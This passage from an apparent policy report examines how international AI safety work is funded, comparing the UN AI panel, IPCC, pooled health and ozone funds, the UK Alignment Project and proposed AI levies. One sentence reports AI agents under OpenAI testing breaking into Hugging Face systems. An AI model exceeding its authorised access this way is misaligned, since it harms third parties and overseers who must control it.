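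In September, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Byline Times, 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such ties don't show that anyone changed the panel's text, but the drawback of keeping the details private is that readers learn about them from an investigation instead of from the panel.

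The dispute has since spread to the panel's choice of subjects. Its first brief covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. They may be wrong about the incident, and nothing suggests that a donor chose the topic. But opaque funding makes it easier for critics to present an ordinary scientific disagreement as a matter of donor influence.

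### How the UN answers

The UN's reply is mostly about who controls the text. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work", and the findings need no UN approval. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report, and they answer to the panel on its content.

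These are real protections, and a donor who wanted to change a finding would have to persuade some of 40 scientists from 37 countries. But the UN has not explained how much the donors gave or on what terms. The Assembly requires members to disclose their interests but does not require anyone to publish them. It also left the panel without agreed rules of procedure, including rules on who decides when a member should step aside. The Council on Foreign Relations says this is because governments could not agree on more detailed principles.

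In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any such role. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance. But the panel has no budget of its own, so it has to depend on whoever offers money, and so far the donors have been rich governments.

### Two other scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, does a similar job with simpler finances. The British government pays for it and hosts its secretariat. The countries and international bodies that back the report nominate experts to advise on it, and the chair and writers have full discretion over the content. Britain doesn't seem to publish the report's cost separately.

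Because the report has a single funder, the source of its money is clear and it needs no fundraising staff, but one finance ministry could end it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are less independent of each other than their separate funding suggests.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It runs on a trust fund of voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and its budget is usually under 10 million Swiss francs a year. The fund pays for meetings and for the travel of scientists from developing countries. Richer governments pay directly for the small offices that support its working groups, and the hundreds of scientists who write its reports work unpaid.

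The authors' unpaid time is probably worth as much as the fund. If 700 authors each give a month a year, and a year of their time costs $150,000, they contribute nearly $9 million annually. Their employers pay for this time, which makes it harder for scientists from poorer universities to take part. Relying on free labour is also risky for an AI panel, because the employers best able to lend experts are the companies whose products the panel assesses.

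The United States was the IPCC's largest donor for many years. When it stopped paying in 2017, French President Macron promised that Europe would cover the gap, and the panel completed its next full assessment. Replacing a donor is much easier when the whole budget is a few million Swiss francs, as the IPCC's is, than when the donor gives $1.3 billion, as the United States gave WHO.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues observe that this is the IPCC's most serious independence problem and that it has little to do with money. In the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Bengio cited the wrangling over that summary as a reason to keep the AI panel's science separate from policy.

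| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Three governments and a foundation, plus staff from UN bodies | The British government | Many governments, through a trust fund and support offices |
| Who approves the text | The members | The chair and writers | Governments, for the summary |
| Time to produce | Four months for the first report | About a year | Six to seven years |
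| Main weakness | Few donors and no published amounts | A single payer | Slow, and governments can weaken the summary |

### The case for voluntary money

The UN panel would probably not exist yet if it had needed dues. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and it reported in under a year, whereas the nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years. A voluntary body needs no ratification, so willing governments can start without waiting for reluctant ones. Starting quickly matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the models can change while a report is being agreed.

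Voluntary contributions can also exceed the limits that members place on dues. In 2022–23 the United States gave WHO about five times as much voluntarily as it paid in dues, which is more than any plausible scale of dues would have required. A few willing countries may be enough to fund a best-shot good such as a testing tool or a scientific assessment. But voluntary contributions are a poor basis for an incident network, because other countries' money can't fill the gap left by a country that stays out.

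Voluntary contributions let donors try out an idea cheaply and drop it if it fails, whereas dues tend to keep an organisation going whether or not it is useful. The danger is that a body that has proved useful stays on trial indefinitely, and its director spends much of each year raising the next year's budget.

### Keeping donors at arm's length

The easiest remedy for the UN panel would be to publish the amount and conditions of every contribution. The Assembly has already asked for contributions to be public, so the secretariat could do this without a new decision by governments. It could do the same with members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend the European agency's more open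 approach for the AI panel, together with a committee that can require members to step aside.

Core funding without strings addresses donors' influence directly, but it is hard to get from goodwill alone. In the 2019 Funding Compact, UN members promised to raise the core share of voluntary money for the UN's development work to 30% by 2023, and they missed the target by a wide margin. A body could instead take a fixed share of each earmarked gift for its core budget. In the earlier example, with dues of 16 and earmarked gifts of 84, a 20% charge would raise the agency's free money from 16 to about 33. Some donors would give less in response, but they would have to cut their gifts a great deal before the incident desk was worse off.

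Multi-year pledges reduce a donor's leverage because a government that has already committed its money can less easily threaten to withhold it. WHO tried this in late 2024 with its first investment round, which collected about $1.7 billion in pledges for 2025–28. For the UN panel, the timing of pledges matters as much as their length because governments may decide in 2027 whether to continue it. Pledges that run past that date would let members write their next report without worrying about who will fund the one after.

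A cap on any one donor's share can cut the budget severely when there are few donors. Suppose the UN panel's four donors gave 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the UN imposed a cap of 25%. Four donors can all stay within 25% only by giving the same amount. If the smallest two couldn't give more than 1, the budget would fall from 10 to 4. A cap of 40% would limit the largest donor to about 2.7 and the total to about 6.7, still a cut of a third.

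It would make more sense to start with no cap, publish each donor's share, and bring in a limit as more donors join. Until then, the body could put part of a large gift into a reserve. A donor has much less influence through money it has already given without conditions than through money the body hopes to receive next year. A reserve of a year's spending would also have let the refugee agency or WHO shrink more slowly, though few donors like their gifts to sit in a bank.

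## When is a pooled fund better than separate national programmes?

A country that wants to pay for AI safety research can run its own grant programme or join a pooled fund, where donors decide together how to spend the money. Pooling helps most when many funders want the same thing and none can cheaply choose and supervise projects alone. It can also dilute each donor's influence. When funders want different things, they tend to earmark their money or take it elsewhere.

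### From pledge to audit

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a large pooled fund that has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

1. Every three years the fund's staff estimate how much they could usefully spend. They then hold a replenishment, which ends in a conference where donors announce pledges.
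2. Each donor turns its pledge into a signed agreement and pays in instalments to a trustee, the World Bank, which holds the money but doesn't decide how to use it.
3. A board sets the strategy and approves grants. Donors and recipients vote as separate blocs, and a motion needs two-thirds of each, so neither side can spend the money over the other's objections.
4. In each country a committee of officials, charities and patients' groups draws up a programme and applies. A panel of independent experts reviews the application.
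5. The fund pays in stages and checks before each payment that the earlier money met agreed targets.
6. Monitors in each country check the spending, and an inspector general who doesn't answer to the fund's managers investigates fraud.

A pledge does not guarantee payment, because a minister can pledge money that parliament has not approved, and the next government can decline to ask for it. In 2025 the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants already under way because it no longer expected to receive everything donors had pledged three years earlier.

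Paying by results works better for some AI projects than for others. It suits a task such as connecting a country's cybersecurity office to an incident desk, which the country can agree to finish by a certain date. A research team cannot promise to discover an alignment method by a deadline, so a research fund has to set milestones that the team controls, such as publishing its code or reporting a failed experiment.

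### Negotiated shares for the ozone layer

The Multilateral Fund is part of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries used little of these chemicals at the time, but their use was growing, and China and India could have undone much of what the rich countries achieved. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the fund to pay developing countries' incremental costs, the extra expense of switching to safer chemicals. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow as China and India joined, which both soon did.

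Contributions to the fund are formally voluntary, but the treaty's members negotiate them much as they would negotiate dues. A technical panel estimates what it will cost developing countries to meet their obligations over the next three years. The members then bargain over the total and divide it among the richer countries using the UN scale of assessments. A richer country may spend up to a fifth of its share on its own projects if the fund's committee approves them. This gives donors some national credit without letting them change the fund's overall plan.

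The committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. It tries to decide by consensus, and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group. Four international agencies, including the World Bank, carry out the projects.

Developing countries ended almost all production and use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2010, and the world has now phased out about 99% of the substances that the original treaty covered. The fund has cost donors more than $4 billion since 1991. Its $965 million budget for 2024–26 is the largest so far.

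Money was only part of the reason. The treaty bans trade in the chemicals with countries that stay out, a handful of companies made most of the substitutes, and rich countries had their own clear interest in avoiding skin cancer. The fund also paid for a known task with a measurable end, which was to stop factories using chlorofluorocarbons.

A version of this could work for the weakest-link parts of AI safety. If an agreement required every country with advanced models to protect them to a certain standard, a fund could pay the extra cost for poorer countries, releasing money as inspectors confirmed the work. Separate national programmes would be clumsier, since each recipient would have to negotiate with a dozen donors that might demand incompatible equipment. But such a fund needs an agreed standard first, and AI doesn't have one yet.

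### Why donors kept earmarking at CGIAR

CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres founded in 1971, is a closer comparison for safety research. Its centres bred high-yielding wheat and rice and gave the seeds and knowledge away. Alston, Pardey and Rao estimated in 2020 that the benefits of its research were about ten times the cost. There was a good case for pooling because plant breeding is roughly a better-shot good and no single country would have financed all of it.

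In the early years most donors gave money that the centres could spend as they judged best. This changed as aid agencies came under pressure to show results in particular places. World Bank evaluators found in 2003 that the share of CGIAR's funding restricted to particular uses had risen from a little over a third in 1992 to well over half in 2002. Spending on raising crop yields, the work that had earned CGIAR its reputation, fell in real terms over the same period, while spending on policy advice and the environment grew.

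The evaluators thought the World Bank had made this worse. The Bank had previously used its own contribution to fill gaps in the centres' budgets. In the 1990s it began matching other donors' contributions at a flat rate, whether or not they were restricted, so donors no longer lost anything by earmarking. Matching only unrestricted contributions would have discouraged earmarking.

In 2010 CGIAR set up a common fund with three "windows", through which donors could give to the system as a whole, a chosen research programme, or an individual centre. Donors could also bypass the fund and pay a centre directly, and much of the money continued to arrive that way. A further reform that began in 2019 aimed to pool at least half of all funding within a few years, but CGIAR fell well short.

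Donors had understandable reasons to fund specific projects instead of the pool. An aid ministry can tell its parliament what its money did if it paid for drought-resistant maize in Malawi, but not if it paid a fiftieth of a global research budget. CGIAR's centres also competed with each other for projects and had little reason to direct a willing donor to the pooled fund.

An AI safety fund would face the same pressure. A government might prefer to support its own universities, and a company might prefer research on problems in its own models. Offering donors a choice of windows probably raises more money than a single pot. But CGIAR's experience suggests that the fund should decide at the start what share must be unrestricted, because that share will be hard to recover later.

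### The Pandemic Fund and the size of the need

After Covid-19, the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that the world should spend about $31 billion a year to prepare for pandemics, and that poorer countries would need about $10.5 billion more a year from abroad. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022 to help fill that gap. It pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff.

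Donor governments hold nine of the 21 votes on the fund's board, governments eligible for grants hold nine, civil society groups two and foundations one. This is more generous to recipients than the World Bank's own board, where votes depend mainly on a country's shareholding.

In its first round, the Pandemic Fund received 179 applications for more than $2.5 billion and awarded $338 million to projects in 37 countries. After two rounds it had awarded $885 million in 75 countries. The fund says these grants brought in another $6 billion from governments and development banks, but it is unclear how much of that would have gone to pandemic preparedness anyway. If a country was already about to borrow $50 million for laboratories, a $10 million grant may have changed little except how the loan was labelled.

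In 2024 the fund asked for $2 billion for the next three years and received pledges of $982 million. Even if donors pay in full, that is about $330 million a year, or 3% of the estimated gap. The Biden administration pledged up to $667 million of the total, about two-thirds, in its last months, and the next administration had little reason to keep that pledge.

A published estimate of need is useful for judging a fund, but it doesn't seem to persuade donors to meet the need. The ozone fund's estimates have more influence because they measure the cost of obligations that the parties have already accepted. No treaty with its own fund requires countries to prepare for a pandemic to a particular standard by a particular date. For now, an estimate of how much AI safety research the world needs would be more like the Pandemic Fund's.

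### How pledges held up when aid fell

Two larger health funds held replenishments in 2025, as the United States and several European governments cut aid. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, held its in June, and the Global Fund held its in November.

| Fund and period | Target | Pledged | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund, 2025–27 | $2bn | $0.98bn | 49% |
| Global Fund, 2026–28 | $18bn | $11.3bn | 63% |
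| Gavi, 2026–30 | $11.9bn | just over $9bn | about 76% |

The pledged amounts are those announced at the conferences, when some donors to the Global Fund had yet to pledge. Three years earlier, the Global Fund had raised $15.7 billion towards the same target. The American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, and Britain's from £1 billion to £850 million. Gavi raised close to the $8.8 billion it had raised in 2020, although the United States had withdrawn all its support. Gavi's board cut the five-year budget to $10 billion.

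Both funds therefore shrank without collapsing. They had been running for more than twenty years and could estimate how many lives each billion dollars saved. The Pandemic Fund was two years old when it asked donors for money, and it offered protection against an event that might not happen for decades. An AI safety fund would be in the same position.

Pooling also doesn't protect recipients from a large donor that decides to stop pooling or to pool less. In September 2025 the American government published a global health strategy based on direct agreements with individual countries, under which it could keep spending heavily on health while giving less to common funds. The United States long supplied a third of the Global Fund's money, and when one donor gives that much, its preference for national programmes puts everyone else's plans at risk.

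### The Alignment Project

The nearest thing to a pooled fund for AI safety research is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started with £15 million in July 2025. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced another £12 million and more partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million total, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That was about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money.

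It is a looser arrangement than the Global Fund. The UK government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture capital for start-ups. The computing support at launch included up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. The charity Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's contribution, so the partners share a selection process more than a pool of money.

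The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It scored them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team strength, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those teams improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About one applicant in thirteen succeeded, but more than half of those shortlisted did, so the work of preparing a full proposal fell mainly on teams with a good chance of funding.

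Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that the fund awarded more than £27 million, which implies an average of about £450,000, although the February announcement described the same sum as the total available. The range of subjects is unusually wide:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
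- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One question is what to let a system remember, since designers can make an AI forget on purpose.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict which kind of model their training will produce.

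A commercial developer might not have paid for any of these. OpenAI itself said that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. All three are also in North America, so paying for them through a purely British programme would have been harder to justify to Parliament.

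OpenAI said that its money would not influence the choice of projects, which is believable because the institute had already designed the process before OpenAI joined. But the field is small, and people's roles overlap. Bengio, whose non-profit received a grant, sits on the fund's advisory board with Zico Kolter, who is also on the board of OpenAI, a donor. The two may have had no part in the selection, since the institute's account of it mentions reviewers and a moderation board but not the advisory board. A short public statement of who stepped aside from which decisions would show whether either man was involved in decisions where he had a conflict of interest.

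The Alignment Project's main weakness is that it is not regularly replenished. In February the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. By late 2026 the fund had supported only the 60 projects. Universities cannot easily hire researchers or train students with funding that may not be renewed. The fund is also small. Its entire £27 million, about $34 million, would cover roughly a week to ten days of what Anthropic alone probably spends on safety computing.

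### A Global Fund for AI

The United Nations has proposed a much larger fund with a different purpose. In September 2024 an advisory body to Secretary-General Guterres recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot. Governments then asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to finance it, and he replied in July 2025.

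Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Those in the lowest have little computing power, unreliable electricity or internet, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. He suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help a group of the lowest-tier countries reach the next tier within two to four years. In February 2026 he set the target at $3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*.

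The money would go on skills, data, affordable computing and national strategies. Very little of it would pay for safety research, so a government would be mistaken to give to this fund as a way of financing alignment research. The fund could pay for some of the activities that make safety work usable, such as training regulators to understand test results. Trained staff would also make a country better able to report incidents.

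Guterres's plan resembles the health funds. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide the spending, independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would close once it had met its goals. Most of the money would come from governments and foundations. He also listed several less familiar sources:

- Technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion a year would take $2 trillion in transactions, and at the lower rate $10 trillion. The donation would be voluntary, so a platform could stop whenever its rivals didn't join.
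- Cryptocurrency exchanges could make similar donations.
- The fund could issue bonds. Donors would sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the fund would spend the proceeds at once. Gavi nearly doubled its money this way in its first five years.
- Creditor countries could cancel debt if the borrower spent the equivalent on AI capacity.
- Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants.

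A bond lets a fund spend donors' future contributions now, in return for paying interest. If donors promise $10 million a year for 15 years and investors want 4% interest, the fund can raise about $111 million today and repay $150 million over the 15 years. Borrowing this way makes sense when early spending is much more valuable than late spending, which may be true of safety research, based on Gan's model. It is less clearly true of data centres, because their chips will be out of date long before the donors finish paying.

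Guterres also proposed a platform where funders would compare plans, and a service to match donated computing and training with countries that want them. He warned that the growing number of AI funds could duplicate each other's administration and compete for the same projects, as climate funds have. A new pooled fund reduces duplication only if donors close or shrink existing funds or programmes.

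The fund had made little progress by the end of the autumn. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that it would not be set up before the session that began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026). In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described it as something Guterres had "called for". AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the opening debate. In the Security Council that week, though, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

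In November a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain and the European Union were among those that objected. Although the vote was not about the fund, it shows that many of the governments best able to pay for one disagree with the majority about how far the UN should be involved. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next UN dialogue on AI. Their participation would cost a tiny fraction of $3 billion.

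By early December, it seems no one had decided to create the fund or announced a pledge to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, and his successor may take it up. But the fund would depend on voluntary money from rich governments, and its prospects are poor while they are cutting aid and doubt the forum that would run it. A few willing countries could start something smaller through a development bank and open it to others later.

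### What pooling gains and what it costs

The most common argument for pooling is that it avoids duplicating forms, reviewers and accountants. Suppose five countries each have $10 million for research, and each would spend $800,000 running its own grant programme. Separately, they would spend $4 million on administration, leaving $46 million for researchers. A pooled fund might cost $1.5 million to run, leaving $48.5 million.

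But large funds often pay through other organisations, which charge a fee. A 7% fee would take another $3.4 million and leave $45.1 million, less than separate programmes would leave. The Alignment Project avoids most of this cost by funding research teams directly. A fund that sends money to poorer countries usually has to use an intermediary, so it will probably save little or nothing on administration.

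Sharing risk is a better reason to pool research money. Suppose there are five approaches to a safety problem, each with an independent 10% chance of working. If five countries separately choose the most fashionable one, the chance of success is still 10%. A single fund that sees all the proposals can back one team on each approach, which raises the chance that at least one works to 41%. Countries could get some of this benefit by publishing what they fund and reading each other's lists, but some would still have to be willing to fund the unfashionable approaches.

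The same concentration makes mistakes more serious. Suppose a sound but unusual proposal has a 30% chance of convincing any given panel of reviewers. If five independent panels consider it, the chance that at least one funds it is 83%. With three panels the chance is 66%, so having a few funds gives much of the benefit. However, AI safety is a small field, and separate panels that invite the same reviewers are not really independent.

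A pooled fund lets researchers apply in one place, which helps small teams most. A well-known university has staff who can apply to five funders, while a small team in Nairobi may have nobody to spare. But if there is only one fund, a rejected team has nowhere else to apply. If separate funders accepted the same initial application form, small teams would get most of the convenience and each funder would still make its own decisions. Researchers can also apply to the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations support.

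National return is the demand that a country's researchers or companies get back roughly what their government put in. The European Space Agency builds this into its contracts, which is part of why governments keep paying. In research, national return lowers quality. Suppose Canada and four other countries each contribute enough for two projects, and four of the ten best proposals are Canadian. A true common pot funds all ten. If each country pays only for its own teams, as happens in many European research programmes, two of the four Canadian proposals go unfunded and weaker ones from other countries take their place.

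Some compromise on this is probably unavoidable. One rule would return half of each country's money to that country and let reviewers award the other half freely. In this example, it would fund all four Canadian teams if the other countries' shares were large enough, and each minister would still have projects to show at home. The ozone fund's 20% allowance for national projects is a smaller concession of the same kind.

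A pooled fund can be nearly as fast as a national programme if one government runs it and others join. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to awards, which is respectable for a new research fund, partly because one institute ran it and the partners didn't have to agree on each grant. Negotiation among many governments is slow, and the Global Fund for AI has been a proposal for more than two years.

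AI safety research would suit a few pooled funds modelled on the Alignment Project, each with a lead institution, published awards and a date for the next round. Pooling is an even better fit for maintaining open testing tools, because every user needs the same software and five versions would add little. Tests of companies' unreleased models should mostly stay national, because they depend on legal powers and confidential access that a fund cannot supply. Something like the ozone fund would be a good way to help poorer countries pay for security and incident reporting, once there is a standard for them to meet.

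## Could a tax or levy on AI pay for it?

Dues, gifts and pooled funds mostly draw on government budgets, so they shrink when governments cut spending. A levy would draw on the AI industry instead, and even a tiny one could raise about as much as a good-sized national institute spends. Keeping the money for safety would be harder, because finance ministries tend to take over levies. The United States has also fought hard against international levies, and the AI taxes politicians have proposed so far would put almost none of their revenue toward safety.

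### Raising money and discouraging harm

Some people want to tax AI to raise money, and others to discourage something harmful. A single levy can do both, up to a point.

Suppose twenty companies each plan to release a powerful model without an outside safety test. Including the cost of delay, a test would cost the first company $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on up to $20 million for the twentieth. The government charges a levy on every untested release, and each company buys the test if the test costs no more than the levy.

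| Levy per untested model | Models tested | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 | $75 million |
| $10 million | 10 | $100 million |
| $15 million | 15 | $75 million |
| $20 million | 20 | Nothing |

Raising the levy up to $10 million increases both the number of models tested and the revenue. Further increases still get more models tested but reduce revenue. At $20 million, every model is tested and the levy raises nothing, which is a good result unless the government had promised the revenue to an inspectorate.

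Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, make a similar point about the AI taxes the US Congress is discussing. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. A tax on windfall profits would avoid this conflict, since companies would still make the same investments, but they think such profits are hard to capture and may be years away.

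A levy to pay for safety work should therefore have a low rate and a broad base that changes little in response. If the aim is instead to deter dangerous behaviour, the levy needs a high rate on a narrow target, and no organisation should depend on the proceeds.

### Earlier international levies

Governments have tried or proposed several levies for international purposes. The two that worked started small and charged for something easy to count.

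| Levy | Who pays, and on what | Rate | Collector | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French air ticket levy | Airlines, for each passenger boarding in France | €7.40 to €120 on ordinary flights, up to €2,100 on private jets | French civil aviation authority | €162–175 million a year in its early years, far more since 2025 | Running, but the money now stays in France |
| Oil pollution funds | Companies receiving over 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year | An amount per tonne, set each year | The funds' own office in London | Depends on spills | Running since 1978 |
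| Cali Fund | Large companies that profit from genetic data | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | A UN fund | First payment: $1,000 | Open, but voluntary |
| Shipping emissions charge | Large ships, for emissions above a limit | $100 or $380 a tonne | International Maritime Organization | $11–13 billion a year (projected) | Not adopted |
| International financial transactions tax | Traders in financial markets | 0.1% | Undecided | Tens, perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars (projected) | Proposal only |

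France introduced a levy on air tickets in 2006 to fund Unitaid, an agency that helps poorer countries get medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The levy had raised €716 million for Unitaid by August 2012, and French state auditors found no loss of air traffic or airline jobs, according to the Leading Group's *Fiche d'information relative à la taxe sur les billets d'avion* (2023). Unitaid says levies have supplied more than two-thirds of its budget. Ten countries have contributed through such a levy at some point, including Chile, South Korea, Mali and Niger.

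The French part of this arrangement ended in 2025. An economy passenger flying within Europe paid €1 at the start and €7.40 from March 2025. The increase was worth €850 million a year, according to *Initial feedback on the increase in TSBA for March 2025* (2025) by the French civil aviation authority (DGAC), which complains that the increase has made French aviation less competitive. The first €270 million now goes to a French transport agency and the rest to the state budget, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *Instructions for Drawing Up the "Solidarity Rate" Declaration* (2026). The budget law that ended this arrangement also ended a similar one for France's tax on share purchases, which had funded aid since 2012. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale objects that this abolished the only instrument that directly supported French aid every year.

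A few months later, France joined Barbados and Kenya in launching a coalition of countries that would tax premium air travel to fund development and climate work, a model France had just abandoned at home.

The oil pollution funds have reserved their money for its intended purpose for much longer. They compensate fishermen, hotels and coastal authorities when a tanker spill costs more than the shipowner's insurance must cover. Each year member governments tell the funds which companies received oil and how much. The members decide how much the funds need, and the funds' London office bills the companies directly. If the funds needed $15 million and the companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes, the rate would be one cent a tonne. The money never passes through a national treasury, so no finance minister can redirect it. When a government fails to report its oil, the funds may withhold compensation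 due to that government's own public bodies.

The Cali Fund has no power to make companies pay. Drug, cosmetics and seed companies use digital records of the genes of wild species, many of them from poorer countries. In 2024 the members of the UN biodiversity treaty agreed that large companies of this kind should pay into the fund to support conservation. It opened in February 2025 and received its first contribution that November, $1,000 from a small AI company.

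*An International Financial Transactions Tax for International Public Goods* (Sagasti 2024) proposes a tax on international financial transactions and estimates that a rate of 0.1% would raise tens of billions of dollars, and possibly hundreds. About forty countries have or recently had a national tax of this type, but agreeing on a joint one is much harder. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide version in 2011, and a smaller group of member states tried to go ahead on their own in 2013, but they never agreed on one.

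National taxes on share trading show how much the choice of tax base matters. Sweden taxed trades made through Swedish brokers in the 1980s, and much of the trading moved to London. Britain's stamp duty applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer lives, so investors can't avoid it by trading abroad. It raises billions of pounds a year.

### The shipping charge

The plan at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, came closest to a global tax. Under the draft that members approved in April 2025, ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes would have to limit the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy. Ships over the limit would buy "remedial units" from a new fund, which would use the money to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83)* (2025).

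The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* puts the framework's projected revenue at $11 billion to $13 billion a year. A flat charge of $100 on every tonne of emissions could raise $40 billion to $60 billion, according to *From Compromise to Consequence*. The IMO's design raises less because it charges only for emissions above a limit, and its revenue would fall further as ships complied.

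Sixty-three governments had supported the draft, and the IMO expected to adopt it in October 2025. The United States then threatened supporters with port restrictions, visa bans and sanctions on individual officials, according to *US helps sink world's first global carbon tax* (Paddison and Freedman, 2025). Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Even a simple majority in favor might not have been enough, because countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn an IMO decision by objecting in writing (*IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, The Maritime Executive, 2025).

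In May 2026 the IMO's secretary-general said the talks were "back on track", according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The talks ended on 4 December without a decision. The United States still rejected any global carbon levy and offered a voluntary reward scheme instead, while Saudi Arabia wanted shipowners to invest directly in cutting emissions. Talks will resume in April 2027, and MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that the charge can't start before 2029. Tuvalu's transport minister spoke of going to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*.

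The shipping charge had advantages that an AI levy would lack. The IMO already regulates the industry, ships already report their fuel use, and the main shipowners' association wanted a decision because its members need to know which ships to order. Even so, one determined government with large markets and few allies at first stopped it twice.

### What the AI proposals would pay for

Most taxes on AI have goals other than safety. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies, employers that automate, and capital in general. It gives their main aims as raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discouraging layoffs and speculation, and limiting the power of large companies.

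A token tax is a charge on AI use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers already bill many customers by the token. In August 2026, Greg Casar and two other Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to tax large AI companies on their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of revenue, and would rise if unemployment went above 5% (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Companies that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax if they used them to cut workforce costs (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026).

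In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage tax on top of the customer's bill. At 10%, a company that sold $1 of tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Because developers might understate the number of tokens, the cloud company that runs the model would check it and report the tax. If the check failed, the cloud company would use an average for that type of model, and as a last resort it would examine the model's inner workings. The tax is meant to address unemployment, falling tax revenue and inequality between countries. Irwin, Wu and Barez contrast these economic risks with the dangerous capabilities that most AI safety researchers have focused on.

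Compute taxes charge for the processing power that developers use to train or run models. A tax on training might affect safety directly by making the largest training runs more expensive. But Gordon and Patel note that its base would shrink as training became more efficient, and it would tax a careful developer as heavily as a reckless one.

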